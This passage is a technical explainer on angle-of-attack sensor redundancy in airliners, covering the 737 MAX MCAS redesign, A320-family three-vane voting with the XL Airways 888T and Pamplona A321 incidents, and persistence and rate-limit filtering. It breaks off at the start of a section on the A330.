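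### Where the investigators differed

The Indonesian investigators listed nine factors that contributed to the Lion Air accident (Molloy, *Lion Air Flight 610*, 2019). They criticised MCAS for relying too heavily on one sensor (Los Angeles Times, *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash*, 2019). They also cited the undetected miscalibration, the missing entries in the technical log and the crew's difficulty in managing the alerts and sharing tasks. In describing the crew's difficulty, they noted that weaknesses in the pilots' performance had already appeared in training (Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives).

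The Ethiopian investigators named only MCAS as the probable cause. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) disagreed with that emphasis and held that the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance. It published its comments after the Ethiopian bureau left them out of the final report (NTSB, 2022), and later disputed several more findings (NTSB, 2023). The BEA also published comments, according to Flightradar24.

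Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* accepts that mistakes in design and certification created the conditions for the accident. It adds that some people involved in the investigation thought pilot performance played an even greater part. These positions are partly compatible. Better flying might have saved either aeroplane, but Boeing's hazard assessment relied on pilots responding promptly and correctly, so a weak response is also evidence against that assessment.

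### One source and repeated authority

Relying on one vane made it easy for false data to activate MCAS. Allowing repeated commands was a separate fault, which determined how much harm could follow.

Comparing the vanes would probably have prevented both accidents, because the left and right readings clearly differed each time. It would not have helped if both vanes had failed alike, as at least two did on the XL Airways A320, and repeated commands could still have driven the stabiliser to its stop. If MCAS had relied on one vane but could issue only a single limited command, a false angle would still have pushed the nose down, but by an amount that pilots in Boeing's simulator had been able to counter. Boeing later changed both the reliance on one vane and the repeated commands, and also limited how far MCAS could move the stabiliser in total.

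How reliable a measurement must be depends on what a computer is allowed to do with it. On Lion Air 610, the same false angle of attack activated the stick shaker, shifted the displayed speed by about 9 kt and caused MCAS to move the stabiliser. The stick shaker distracted the crew but did not move a control surface, while MCAS could make the aeroplane uncontrollable. A single vane might have been acceptable for a function that could move the stabiliser only once and by 0.6 degrees. Boeing raised the limit fourfold at low Mach, but MCAS still relied on one vane. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), by a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, describes a change in MCAS from "relatively benign" to "much more aggressive".

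MCAS also repeated its commands without new evidence that they were needed. If the angle of attack is truly high, it should decrease when MCAS moves the nose down. A reading that stays high after several commands therefore makes a faulty vane more likely, but MCAS responded only by trimming again. The captain's nose-up trim inputs were also evidence against the commands, because the captain could see the pitch, speed and altitude. MCAS used each input only to start a five-second wait before its next command.

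## The MCAS redesign: what comparing two vanes can and cannot do

After the two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing rewrote the flight control software so that MCAS compares both angle-of-attack vanes before it acts. The aeroplane still has only two vanes, which limits what the comparison can show. If α is the true angle of attack, and e_L and e_R are the errors of the left and right vanes, the difference between the readings is:

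(α + e_L) − (α + e_R) = e_L − e_R

Subtracting one vane's reading from the other cancels the true angle and leaves only the difference between their errors. A large difference shows that at least one vane is wrong but not which one, because a left vane reading 21 degrees too high gives the same difference as a right vane reading 21 degrees too low. If both vanes have the same error, the difference is zero and the comparison does not detect it.

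A disagreement therefore gives a computer no basis for choosing a vane, but it is a good reason to stop acting if the aeroplane can fly safely without the automated function. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), the order that made the redesign compulsory, applies this reasoning to MCAS. Without MCAS, the control column feels lighter near a stall than the rules allow for an aeroplane with no faults. After a failure, the rules require only that the aeroplane can keep flying and land safely, as a twin-engined airliner must be able to do on one engine. The FAA concluded from analysis, simulation and flight tests that a 737 MAX without MCAS meets this requirement, because the pilot can still lower the nose by pushing the column forward.

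### The 5.5-degree limit and the middle value

Each flight control computer now receives readings from both vanes, along separate paths. Once the flaps are up, a "split-vane monitor" compares the two readings. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the software switches off MCAS for the rest of the flight, according to the FAA. It also switches off Speed Trim, a related function that moves the stabiliser as airspeed changes. A SPEED TRIM FAIL light comes on, and the airline must repair the fault before the next flight.

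Boeing based the 5.5-degree limit on sensor tolerances and on brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage. A lower limit would catch smaller errors, but it could switch off MCAS when both vanes were working properly.

While the readings stay within the limit, the software combines them into one value by taking the median of the left reading L, the right reading R, and its own previous result m, which starts at zero.

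m(now) = median( L, R, m(previous) )

This protects against a vane that oscillates. Suppose the right vane correctly reads a steady 4 degrees while the left one swings between 1 and 7. Once the result is 4, it stays at 4, because 4 is always the middle number. An average of the two vanes would swing between 2.5 and 5.5.

A constant error gets through more easily. As the angle of attack rises, the result follows the lower reading, and as the angle falls, it follows the higher one. If one vane reads 5 degrees too low, MCAS acts only when the true angle is 5 degrees past the threshold. If one reads 5 degrees too high, MCAS starts on time but doesn't return the stabiliser until the true angle is 5 degrees below the usual reset point. A commenter on the draft directive objected that MCAS would be using vanes whose readings differed by up to 5.5 degrees. The FAA replied that it had tested offsets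 up to that size and found the design safe.

### Limits on what MCAS may do

The redesign also limits the harm if a false angle gets past the comparison. MCAS now acts only if the angle of attack rises above its threshold after the flaps are up and while the pilots are flying by hand. A vane already reading above the threshold when the flaps came up would not trigger MCAS unless the reading dropped below the threshold and rose above it again.

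MCAS may then give only one command for each high-angle event, instead of repeating it as the original design did. Boeing kept the command's limit of 2.5 degrees at low Mach numbers. If a pilot uses the trim switches, MCAS pauses. It may resume if the angle is still high and increasing, but only to finish the same command. It cannot start a new one until the angle has fallen well below the threshold.

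A further cap covers a series of separate events. The software records the stabiliser's position when MCAS first acts and compares later positions with it. If the difference reaches a set limit, MCAS and Speed Trim switch off for the rest of the flight. At that limit, the pilots can still hold level flight with the elevator, the hinged surface that the control column moves, without touching the trim. The recorded position resets after one minute on autopilot or five minutes of manual flight below the threshold. The FAA doesn't expect the cap to take effect, given the other changes.

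The two flight control computers also check each other. Boeing and the FAA had found a very rare computer failure that could move the stabiliser and would need a timely response from the pilots. Each computer now calculates what trim command the other should be giving, and blocks the other's trim commands if they differ from this for a total of one second. For this check, the standby computer uses the same input data as the operating one, so the check can detect a faulty computer but not a faulty vane. Two working computers given the same false angle will calculate the same wrong command.

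### Three faults worked through

The angles in these examples are illustrative. In each case the flaps are up and the autopilot is off.

| Fault | True angle | Left vane | Right vane | Previous result | New result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left vane breaks off | 3° | 40° | 3° | 3° | 3° | 37° |
| Both vanes read too high | 3° | 20° | 20° | 3° | 20° | 0° |
| Both vanes stuck, then the angle rises | 15° | 2° | 2° | 2° | 2° | 0° |

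In the first case, a bird breaks off the left vane, and a counterweight inside the sensor falls and produces a high reading. The middle value stays at 3 degrees, so MCAS does not activate even before the split-vane monitor switches it off.

The AOA DISAGREE message now works on every MAX, but it still appears on both pilots' displays only after the vanes differ by 10 degrees for ten seconds. A steady difference of 7 degrees would switch off MCAS without triggering the message. The pilots would see the SPEED TRIM FAIL light, which requires no action, whereas for AOA DISAGREE they would use the unreliable airspeed checklist.

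In the second case, the monitor finds no difference, so neither warning appears. If 20 degrees is above the threshold, MCAS moves the stabiliser nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second, and a full command takes about nine seconds. The reading then stays at 20 degrees, which prevents another command. The FAA found in tests that pilots could control a single activation with the column alone. The aeroplane's safety therefore depends on the limits on MCAS rather than on the comparison.

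The FAA considered it very unlikely that both vanes would suffer the same damage at once. If birds hit one vane and later the other, the first strike switches off MCAS before the second. This argument is convincing for bird strikes, but less so for a cause that can affect both vanes in the same way, such as the water that froze in the sensors of the XL Airways A320. The FAA answered concerns about weather by pointing out that manufacturers test and qualify the sensors for their operating environment, but the water in the A320's sensors came from a badly done wash, not from weather.

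The third case resembles that accident. MCAS stays inactive as the wing approaches a stall, which the FAA considers safe in itself, but no light comes on to show the crew that MCAS is unavailable. More seriously, the stick shaker may also stay silent, because it too depends on the vanes.

### When one vane reports its own failure

If the air data computer detects an electrical failure in one vane, it flags that vane's reading as invalid. This identifies the faulty vane, so MCAS continues with the other one alone, without the split-vane monitor or the middle-value selection.

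The British Airline Pilots Association (BALPA) and Turkey's civil aviation authority were among those who objected to parts of this arrangement and wanted MCAS to be unavailable after certain sensor failures. The FAA replied that a second, undetected failure on the same flight would be extremely improbable, and that even then MCAS would act only once. But the FAA had also concluded that the aeroplane is safe without MCAS, so the benefit of keeping it running on a single vane looks small.

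### A fault that grew for three years

A comparison can also miss a fault if the difference between the two readings stays below its limit. In February 2018, the right angle-of-attack sensor on a Transavia Boeing 737-800, an older model without MCAS, caused disagreement alerts on two consecutive flights. BEA's *Incidents to the Boeing 737* (2020) traces the fault back to March 2015, a few weeks after the aeroplane entered service. In the recorded data, the left reading changed freely with the airflow, while the right one moved in steps that grew longer over the years. The aeroplane had made nearly 4,400 flights by the time of the first alerts.

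A sticky substance, mostly epoxy resin, had contaminated one of the two electrical sensors inside the vane unit and was stopping it from turning. The BEA could not establish whether the contamination happened during manufacture or later. The manufacturer thought three years of abnormal loads had probably damaged the gears linking the two sensors. When investigators heated the unit to its operating temperature, the two sensors' readings differed by about 100 degrees of angle.

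The first alerts came on a flight from Norwich, just after a maintenance inspection in which technicians had turned both vanes by hand and noticed nothing wrong. According to FlightGlobal, the BEA could not explain why the alerts began then, but thought the handling might have made the fault worse. At 20,000 ft, the two pilots' displays differed by about 2,000 ft in altitude and 30 to 40 kt in speed. A technician checked the vane overnight and found it moved freely, but did not run a computer test that the manual required after an AOA DISAGREE alert. The next day, the aircraft had the same alerts on a flight with 173 passengers and turned back to Paris. The computer test then showed error messages, and the vane clicked and resisted turning.

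The recordings do not show exactly how far apart the readings behind the alert were, because the alert compares one particular electrical sensor from each vane unit and the recorder may have stored data from the other one. On the two flights with alerts, the fault was even less visible in the recorded data than on earlier flights. The BEA therefore says only that the difference was probably too small or too brief to trigger an alert before those flights. For the same reason, nobody can say whether a 5.5-degree limit would have caught the fault earlier.

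The recorded data contained evidence of the fault for almost three years. An alert based only on the current difference between the two vanes' readings cannot use a pattern that develops over hundreds of flights. A maintenance program that compared how freely the vanes moved might have found the problem well before 2018.

The crew of the first flight worked out which side was wrong because the captain's airspeed matched the standby indicator. The 737 has no third angle-of-attack reading to check against when the two vanes disagree.

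### Whether two vanes are enough

The FAA received about 230 submissions on the draft directive. BALPA, the families of the Ethiopian Airlines victims and many others wanted at least three angle-of-attack values, so that the system could exclude a faulty one and keep working. Some suggested calculating the extra value from other measurements instead of adding a vane. The FAA replied that MCAS did not have to keep working after a failure, so it did not need the extra source.

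The FAA's argument holds for MCAS alone, as long as the two vanes disagree by more than the limit. But switching off MCAS does not prevent the other effects of a bad vane, such as the false stall warning and conflicting airspeeds on Lion Air 610. The pilots would still have to work out which side to trust.

Other regulators asked for more. The European regulator, EASA, wanted another source of angle-of-attack data. Canada's regulator required a way to turn off a false stick shaker because it thought the constant noise and vibration affected pilots' ability to fly safely.

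Boeing's answer to these concerns is an "enhanced angle-of-attack system", which it developed for the 737-10, the largest MAX. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes five software monitors that check whether each vane behaves as expected in a particular situation, and gives three examples:

- As the nose rises at take-off, the vane should briefly turn to a high angle.
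- Once the aeroplane has gained enough speed, the vane should read close to zero.
- A very high reading together with a loss of heater current suggests that something has hit the vane.

If a vane fails a check, the software stops its data from reaching other systems or substitutes a default value. An AOA FAIL message then shows the pilots whether the left or right vane is at fault. A switch lets them silence the stick shaker if a false reading passes the checks.

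These checks can identify a bad vane without a third one because they compare each vane with what the aeroplane is doing. They might also catch some faults that affect both vanes. Two vanes reading 20 degrees in fast, level flight would agree with each other but fail a check that expects readings close to zero. Two vanes frozen near the normal cruise angle would still pass that check.

Boeing tested the system by simulating failures in flight, and says that the monitors caught them. Its engineers also searched several million flight records from the MAX and the previous generation of 737s, and concluded that the new monitors would have caught every angle-of-attack sensor failure they found. This is encouraging, but it is the manufacturer's own assessment of past failures, and the article gives no rate of false alarms. A future fault may look different from those in the records, which is one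 reason to have the switch.

### The retrofit law and its deadlines

The US requirement to fit the new system came from a dispute over cockpit alerts. A 2020 law required newly certified airliners to have a modern crew-alerting system. AVweb's *Congress Smooths MAX 10, 7 Certifications* reports that Boeing resisted applying it to the last two MAX models because it wanted similar cockpits across all versions. In December 2022, Congress exempted those models but required safety improvements on every MAX.

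The law requires a "synthetic enhanced angle of attack system", according to the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025). Boeing describes this as additional software checks on the existing two vanes, although AVweb calls it a third angle-of-attack sensor. The law also requires a way to shut off false stall and overspeed warnings. In December 2025, the FAA told airlines in *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* that Boeing must pay for the changes.

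The deadlines depended on when the FAA certified the 737-10. Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026) reports that test flights, which included the enhanced system, ended in July 2026. CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10, deliveries to commence* (2026) reports that the FAA issued the certificate on 20 October 2026, after requiring the angle-of-attack improvements. From October 2027, any newly built MAX must have the system to receive its first US airworthiness certificate. From October 2029, aircraft already in service must have it too, according to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*.

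Boeing expects to deliver the first 737-10s in 2027 (WBJB, *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max*, 2026). At the start of December 2026, Canada's regulator expected to approve the model within weeks (Johnsson and Slutsken, *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10*, 2026). Airlines can fly their existing MAX aircraft in the United States without the enhanced system until the 2029 deadline. Until an airline fits it, its MAX aircraft rely on the two-vane comparison and the limits Boeing placed on MCAS in 2020.

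## Voting among three sensors when two fail alike

The Airbus A320 family has three angle-of-attack vanes, so its computers can identify a reading that disagrees with the other two. satcom.guru's *737 AoA and Redundancy* (2019), by a former Boeing avionics engineer, attributes the third vane to Airbus's aim of keeping the aeroplane within safe limits automatically, even after one vane fails.

Voting among three sensors identifies the reading that disagrees with the other two, and that reading is the faulty one only if the other two are correct. On XL Airways Flight 888T in 2008 and a Lufthansa A321 in 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack vanes froze at nearly the same angle, so the majority was wrong.

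### How three readings outvote one

The simplest vote takes the median of the three values. Suppose two vanes correctly read 3.9 and 4.1 degrees and the third fails. If the third reads 40 degrees, the median is 4.1. If it reads −40, the median is 3.9. If it reads something between 3.9 and 4.1, the median is that reading, which is close enough to the truth to do no harm. One bad reading can never move the median outside the range of the two good ones. Averaging the three values would not give this protection, since a reading of 40 degrees would make the average 16.

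Computers usually also exclude a source that differs too much from the others for too long. The median alone can handle one failure, but excluding the failed source helps if a second one fails. Suppose the true angle is 4 degrees and one vane sticks at 20. The median stays at 4. If a second vane later fails and reads 22, the median jumps to 20. If the computer had already excluded the first vane, it would compare 4 with 22 and could at least stop using both.

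The A320 family uses a variation of three-sensor voting, according to the *Interim Report* (2015) from BFU, Germany's accident investigation authority. Two elevator aileron computers (ELACs) compare each angle of attack value with the mean of all three. If one value differs from the mean by more than a set limit, the ELACs reject the whole air data reference (ADR) that supplied it. As long as ADR 1 and ADR 2 both pass, the ELACs calculate with those two alone and use the third value only for the comparison.

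If two vanes freeze at an angle c while the true angle is α, the mean is (2c + α)/3, and the distances from it are:

healthy vane: ⅔ |α − c|, each frozen vane: ⅓ |α − c|

The healthy vane is twice as far from the mean as each frozen one, so it reaches the rejection limit first. With an illustrative limit of 2 degrees, the computers would reject it once the true angle had moved 3 degrees from the frozen one. If they compared each vane with the median instead, they would reject the healthy vane even sooner.

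### What independence is worth

Voting works as long as two sensors rarely fail together. Suppose, as a worked example, that each vane fails with a probability p of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. Three different pairs of vanes could fail, so if the failures are independent, the probability that two fail in the same hour is about:

3p² = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰

Now suppose that 1% of a vane's failures come from a cause that also disables another vane. Reliability engineers call this share the beta factor, β. The probability of losing two vanes together becomes about:

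βp = 0.01 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷

That is more than 300 times the figure for independent failures, and 100 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. Shared causes would add no more risk than coincidence only if they accounted for at most about one failure in 33,000. At the assumed failure rate, a fleet would need over 3 billion vane-hours to produce 33,000 failures, so no manufacturer could show that the share is this low by counting failures.

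Adding more vanes of the same kind would not help much. With five vanes, three would have to fail to form a false majority, and the probability of three independent failures in an hour is about 10⁻¹⁴. But water or ice that reaches every vane still disables them all, so the probability of a false majority stays near 10⁻⁷. Copies of the same software share errors in a similar way, and learned models trained on the same data can too.

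Two independent failures don't always defeat the vote, because they often produce different wrong values. If one vane reads −10 degrees and another 30, the median is still the third vane's correct reading. But the calculation assumes that someone finds and repairs a failed vane within the hour. If a stuck vane goes unnoticed for 100 hours, the rate of paired independent failures rises to about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

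Voting works especially badly when angle-of-attack vanes freeze. Vanes that freeze at the same moment stick at the angle the airflow had then, so their readings agree and look reasonable.

### XL Airways 888T: a protection that could not act

On 27 November 2008, an A320 left Perpignan on a check flight at the end of its lease. According to BEA's *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, two XL Airways Germany pilots and a pilot from the owner, Air New Zealand, were in the cockpit, and four engineers were also on board. Albright (2016) reproduces the detailed findings from the BEA's report.

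Water from the badly done wash three days earlier was still inside sensors 1 and 2. Between 15:04 and 15:06, soon after the aeroplane reached 32,000 ft, the water froze and both vanes stopped at local angles of 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, which were normal for cruise. (A local angle is the angle measured at the vane, before correction for airflow around the fuselage.) The vanes did not move again, and no system warned the crew.

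The crew planned to test the A320's high angle-of-attack protection, which should stop the wing from stalling as the aeroplane slows, even if the pilot holds the sidestick fully back. Airbus's manual for acceptance flights places the test at about 14,000 ft, and the Air New Zealand pilot had told the others that they should not do it during the approach. But air traffic control had refused the crew's planned manoeuvres because they were not in the flight plan. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes the BEA's finding that this refusal disturbed the rest of the flight because the crew had to improvise to finish the checks. They did the low-speed test at 3,000 ft on the way back to Perpignan.

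| Time (UTC) | Altitude | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:44:30 | 3,000 ft | 136 kt | Captain levels off in landing configuration |
| 15:44:44 | 2,980 ft | 123.5 kt | Lowest speed for normal use |
| 15:44:58 | 2,940 ft | 107 kt | Minimum speed for the test |
| 15:45:05 | 2,910 ft | 99 kt | Stall warning; crew selects full thrust |
| 15:45:15 | About 2,580 ft | 100 kt | Flight controls change to direct law |
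| 15:45:44 | 3,788 ft | Below 40 kt | Nose 57 degrees above the horizon |
| 15:46:07 | 340 ft (last value) | 263 kt (last value) | Recording ends |

The frozen vanes also corrupted the speed scale, which shows the speed at which the protection should begin. Lift has to equal weight in level flight, so the lift coefficient CL varies with 1/V². If V is the present speed, α the measured angle and α_prot the angle at which the protection begins, the speed for the scale is, in simplified form:

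V_prot = V √( CL(α) / CL(α_prot) )

With α frozen, the square root is constant, so V_prot falls in proportion to V. The BEA found in the recorded data that the displayed limits were too low and proportional to airspeed. However much the captain slowed down, the aeroplane could not reach the displayed limit.

Other data showed that something was wrong. The A320's flight augmentation computers (FACs) estimate the aeroplane's weight from its angle of attack, while the flight management system subtracts the fuel burned from the take-off weight. The two weights no longer matched, and a "CHECK GW" (gross weight) message appeared on a cockpit display, but the crew did not notice it. The test programme also listed minimum speeds, which nobody called out. Stopping at the listed minimum speed would have ended the test before the stall, regardless of the vane readings.

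The BEA inferred that the third vane was still working because the stall warning sounded close to the correct angle. The aeroplane therefore warned of a stall while its stall protection stayed inactive.

By then, the automatic trim had also made recovery harder. While the captain held the nose up as speed fell, it moved the stabiliser from −4.4 to −11.2 degrees, its nose-up stop. On the A321, a closely related model, the high angle-of-attack protection stores the trim position when it activates and prevents further nose-up trim. If the A320's protection worked the same way, the frozen vanes removed this limit too.

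Ten seconds after the warning, the control law changed. CONF iture and vilas (2015), on a pilots' forum, quote an explanation that appears to come from the BEA's report. The high angle of attack and the rolling made the airflow uneven, so the speeds from ADR 1 and ADR 2 diverged, and first the FACs and then the ELACs rejected all three ADRs. With the aeroplane in landing configuration, the controls went straight to direct law, in which the sidestick moves the surfaces without automatic trim or stall protection. The comparison that rejected these speeds had earlier passed two false angles of attack because they agreed.

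The stabiliser stayed at its nose-up stop. A message to trim by hand appeared, but nobody touched the trim wheel. The engines, mounted under the wings, pushed the nose up further at full thrust. The captain briefly regained nearly level flight at about 2,250 ft, but the nose rose again despite full forward sidestick, and the aeroplane stalled a second time. It hit the sea about a minute after the first stall warning.

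The BEA attributed the accident to the loss of control after an improvised test of a protection that the frozen vanes had disabled. It also found that, in the watertightness tests used to qualify the sensors, manufacturers had mounted them differently from how they are mounted on the aeroplane. The BEA did not think this had contributed to the accident, but recommended that tests reproduce the real installation, as satcom.guru reports.

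### The A321 near Pamplona: a protection that would not stop

On 5 November 2014, an A321 took off from Bilbao in rain with 109 people on board. Within ten minutes, at about 19,500 ft and −35 °C, angle-of-attack vane 1 froze at 4.2 degrees and vane 2 at 4.6, while the aeroplane kept climbing normally. These are corrected angles from the BFU's report, unlike the local angles recorded for the Perpignan flight.

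AlphaProt is Airbus's name for the angle of attack at which the protection begins. It decreases as Mach number rises, as does AlphaMax, the highest angle a pilot can command with the sidestick fully back. At Mach 0.675, AlphaProt was 4.2 degrees and AlphaMax was 5.8. The ELACs calculated an angle 0.3 degrees above AlphaProt, although the wing was not close to a stall.

The autopilot was still engaged, and in that state the protection activates only at AlphaProt plus 1 degree. The captain noticed that the protection band on the speed scale was rising unusually fast. The co-pilot reduced the rate of climb so that the aeroplane could accelerate. Accelerating is a sensible response to a high angle of attack, because more speed lets the wing carry the same weight at a smaller angle. Here it also raised the Mach number, which lowered AlphaProt further while the frozen readings stayed the same.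 When the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, the 1-degree margin disappeared and the protection activated at once.

When the vanes work, this protection lowers the nose until the angle of attack falls to AlphaProt, then stops. Here the vanes were frozen, so the measured angle could not fall. As the nose dropped, the aeroplane gained speed and its Mach number rose, which lowered AlphaProt and widened the gap between it and the measured angle. Although the co-pilot moved the sidestick up to three-quarters of the way back over 15 seconds, the nose went from 4.5 degrees above the horizon to 3.5 degrees below it, and the rate of descent reached about 4,000 ft per minute.

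About 45 seconds after disengaging the autopilot, the co-pilot remarked on the weak response. The captain took over, pulled the sidestick fully back and levelled the aeroplane at 27,000 ft. A full pull might not have worked at a higher Mach number. With the sidestick fully back, the computers aim for AlphaMax, which falls as the Mach number rises. If AlphaMax falls below the frozen angle, the computers keep lowering the nose because the measured angle is still above their target. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0135R3* (2018) describes this worst case, in which no sidestick input stops the descent.

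The ELACs rejected ADR 3, the correct source, 62 seconds after the autopilot disengaged. The rejection did not cause the descent, because the ELACs were already calculating from ADR 1 and ADR 2 alone. Using the median of all three would have helped little. With the third vane reading lower, the median would have been 4.2 degrees, exactly the AlphaProt threshold at Mach 0.675, and a small increase in Mach number would have activated the protection.

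The rejection of vane 3, which was healthy, misled the people looking for the fault. For most of the next hour, the captain had to hold the sidestick more than halfway back to stay level. The autopilots would not engage, and the stored trim position prevented further nose-up trim. No procedure in the crew's handbook fitted the situation. The crew restarted the FACs one after the other, which did not help. The maintenance display showed a fault message for vane 3. The airline's technicians suggested by text message that the crew retrieve the three angle-of-attack values and, if necessary, switch off ADR 3. The crew switched it off, saw no change, and switched it on again.

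About seven minutes after the descent began, the aeroplane had automatically sent all three angle-of-attack values to the ground. Technicians looked at the values and wrote at 08:52 that vanes 1 and 2 might be frozen. Five minutes later they suggested that switching off ADR 2 alone might be enough. The crew did so at 08:59, which was 55 minutes after the descent began. The flight controls changed to alternate law, which has no high angle-of-attack protection of this kind, and the pilots no longer had to pull back on the sidestick. The autopilot and automatic trim worked again, and the aeroplane landed at its destination.

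The remedy worked without anyone finding a correct angle of attack. ADR 1 was still on and supplying a frozen value, but with ADR 3 rejected and ADR 2 off, the flight control system no longer had enough sources to run the function that was misusing the data.

### Silence and false action from the same fault

On both aeroplanes, two vanes froze at an ordinary angle, but the outcomes differed because the protection's activation threshold differed. On approach to Perpignan, in landing configuration and at a low Mach number, the threshold was well above the frozen angle, so the protection could never activate. On the climb near Pamplona, the threshold fell below the frozen angle, so the protection activated and could not switch off.

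| | XL Airways 888T | A321 near Pamplona |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen reading | Below the threshold | Above the threshold |
| True angle of attack | Rose until the wing stalled | Stayed below the stall |
| Effect of the fault | Protection stayed off | Protection pushed the nose down |
| Healthy third vane | Triggered the stall warning | Rejected after 62 seconds |
| Time from freezing to loss of normal control | About 40 minutes | About 7 minutes |

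A protection that fails to activate does no harm until it is needed. Most flights never come near a stall, so the A320 might have landed safely with frozen vanes if the crew had skipped the test. But pilots who do not know they have lost the protection may accept a risk because they expect it to work.

False action is dangerous immediately, without a second event, but the pilots feel it. If the vanes freeze near 4 degrees, it also requires a high Mach number, which airliners reach at high altitude, where they usually have room to recover. That room does not help if even full back sidestick cannot stop the descent. Seven people died at Perpignan and nobody was hurt near Pamplona, but two flights are too few to say which kind of failure is worse.

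When a protection is doubtful, it is better to switch it off and tell the pilots. The aircraft loses the function, but the crew knows to keep a safe speed without it. In these two cases, the comparison between vanes could not trigger that warning because it was designed to find one bad source among three.

### Procedures, new vanes and new software

Airbus and the regulators already knew that several vanes could fail together. DGAC's *Angle of attack sensors simultaneous positioning at high angle* (1991), a French directive on the A320, describes such a fault in its title. In 2012, all three vanes on an A330 jammed during a climb, and the protection activated as the Mach number rose. EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2012-0264-E* (2012) reports that investigators suspected the conical plates on which the vanes were mounted. To improve safety, an earlier EASA directive had required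 similar plates on some of the A320 family, which gave every vane the same suspected weakness.

Airbus wrote an emergency procedure for aircraft with those plates, *A318/A319/A320/A321 Temporary Revision TR286 issue 1.0 AOA Blocked* (2012). It tells pilots to leave one ADR on, switch off the other two, and not increase speed. It also lists signs of blocked vanes that pilots can see without knowing the angle of attack. In steady flight, for example, the red AlphaMax strip may completely hide the AlphaProt strip beside it. With the autopilot on, the AlphaProt strip may jump by more than 30 kt during a turn or pitch change.

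Once an airline had replaced the conical plates with flat ones, it had to remove this procedure from the manual. The A321 incident showed that the plates were not the only cause of blockages, so crews could still need the procedure after the replacement. The crew near Pamplona had to work out a recovery with technicians by text message, two years after Airbus had found one. The flat plates also introduced a shared error. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2014-0103* (2014) records that a mistake in Airbus's instructions led to several incorrect installations on A330s and A340s, which slightly changed the measured angle.

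Airbus sent a new procedure to all A320-family operators on 8 December 2014, and EASA made it compulsory the next day. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* required similar instructions for the A330 and A340 in the United States.

The BFU watched the manufacturer, UTC Aerospace Systems (UTAS), examine all three vanes from the A321 and found no damage or contamination that explained the blockage. EASA still concluded that certain UTAS vanes, and some older ones made by Sextant/Thomson, seemed more vulnerable to bad weather than a newer Thales model designed for heavy rain. Airlines then had to replace the UTAS vanes on the captain's and first officer's sides within 4 to 22 months from June 2015, depending on the aircraft and the part. They may keep one UTAS type in the standby position.

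Using vanes from different manufacturers reduces the chance that one weakness stops all three. But the captain's and first officer's vanes are now usually the same Thales model, and the A321's ELACs used the readings from those two positions. A weakness in that model could again let two wrong readings outvote a correct one.

Airbus also changed the ELAC software. According to the US Department of Transportation, version L97+ improves the detection of blocked vanes, including several blocked at once, and the FAA required it across the A320 family. On a pilots' forum, Rocket3837 and Fursty Ferret (2023) give an unofficial account of how it works. They say the computers check each vane's angle against the load factor (lift divided by weight). If the load factor rises in a turn or a pull-up at constant speed, the angle of attack must rise too. Two vanes that stay still are then suspect even if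 they agree, and the computers can reject both and change to alternate law.

A check based on accelerometers can override a false majority because accelerometers do not freeze with the vanes. It provides little evidence in steady flight, when the load factor stays close to 1 and a frozen vane can look normal. Just before the incident, the A321 entered a 15-degree bank, at which a level turn needs only 3.5% more lift than straight and level flight.

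satcom.guru argues that checks of this kind do more for safety than an extra vane, and that a third vane without them adds complexity and may even make the data less available. The two flights support the first part of that argument. The third vane near Pamplona was correct and the computers discarded it, while the weight comparison on the Perpignan flight had detected a discrepancy without any vote. But the third vane also gave the Perpignan crew their only stall warning, so it was useful to a system that did not require it to win a majority.

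EASA now lets airlines remove the emergency procedure from the A320-family manuals, but only if the aeroplane has both the newer software and approved vanes on the captain's and first officer's sides.

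## Filtering over time: the Qantas 72 data spikes

Voting compares several sensors at the same moment. A computer can also compare a reading with earlier ones and wait before it acts on a change. Many false readings last only a fraction of a second, so a short wait often keeps them from affecting the controls. On Qantas 72, an Airbus A330, two of the three angle-of-attack sources were correct throughout, and the computers filtered out most of the false data from the third. The computers still pitched the aeroplane down because two false readings came 1.2 seconds apart.

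### Persistence times, held values and rate limits

A persistence time is how long a reading must look wrong before a computer rejects its source. If x is the reading, r a reference such as the median of all the sources, and δ the largest difference allowed, the computer rejects the source only if

|x(t) − r(t)| > δ without a break for longer than T

Without this wait, the computer could reject a healthy sensor because of a single gust or corrupted message. Detectors that flag unfamiliar inputs to learned models can use the same method to avoid false alarms. The drawback is that, for up to T seconds, the computer has a suspect source that it has not yet rejected.

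During this period, the computer holds the last value it accepted and uses that instead of the suspect one. The held value goes out of date as the true quantity changes. If the angle of attack rises by 3 degrees per second, a value held for 1.2 seconds ends up 3.6 degrees too low, which is more than twice the A330's usual margin to the stall warning in cruise. A hold therefore has to end soon, and the designer has to decide what the computer should do next.

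A rate limit restricts how fast the output can follow the input. The rate-of-change check discussed for Turkish Airlines 1951 discards a reading that jumps too far, but a rate limit lets part of the jump through:

y(now) = y(previous) + (x − y(previous)), with the change cut to at most ± R Δt

Here y is the output, R is the fastest change allowed and Δt is the time between samples. With an illustrative limit of 10 degrees per second and a sample every 40 milliseconds (ms), the output can move by only 0.4 degrees per sample. A 50-degree spike that lasts one sample therefore has almost no effect, but a false reading that lasts three seconds moves the output by 30 degrees.

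| Method | Protects against | Cost | Fault that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence time | Rejecting a healthy source after a brief disturbance | A failed source stays in use for longer | One that keeps returning to normal before the time is up |
| Held value | Using suspect data during the wait | The stored value goes out of date | One that is present when the hold ends |
| Rate limit | Sudden jumps in the output | Real changes arrive late | One that lasts, or that grows slowly |

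### How the A330 processed angle of attack

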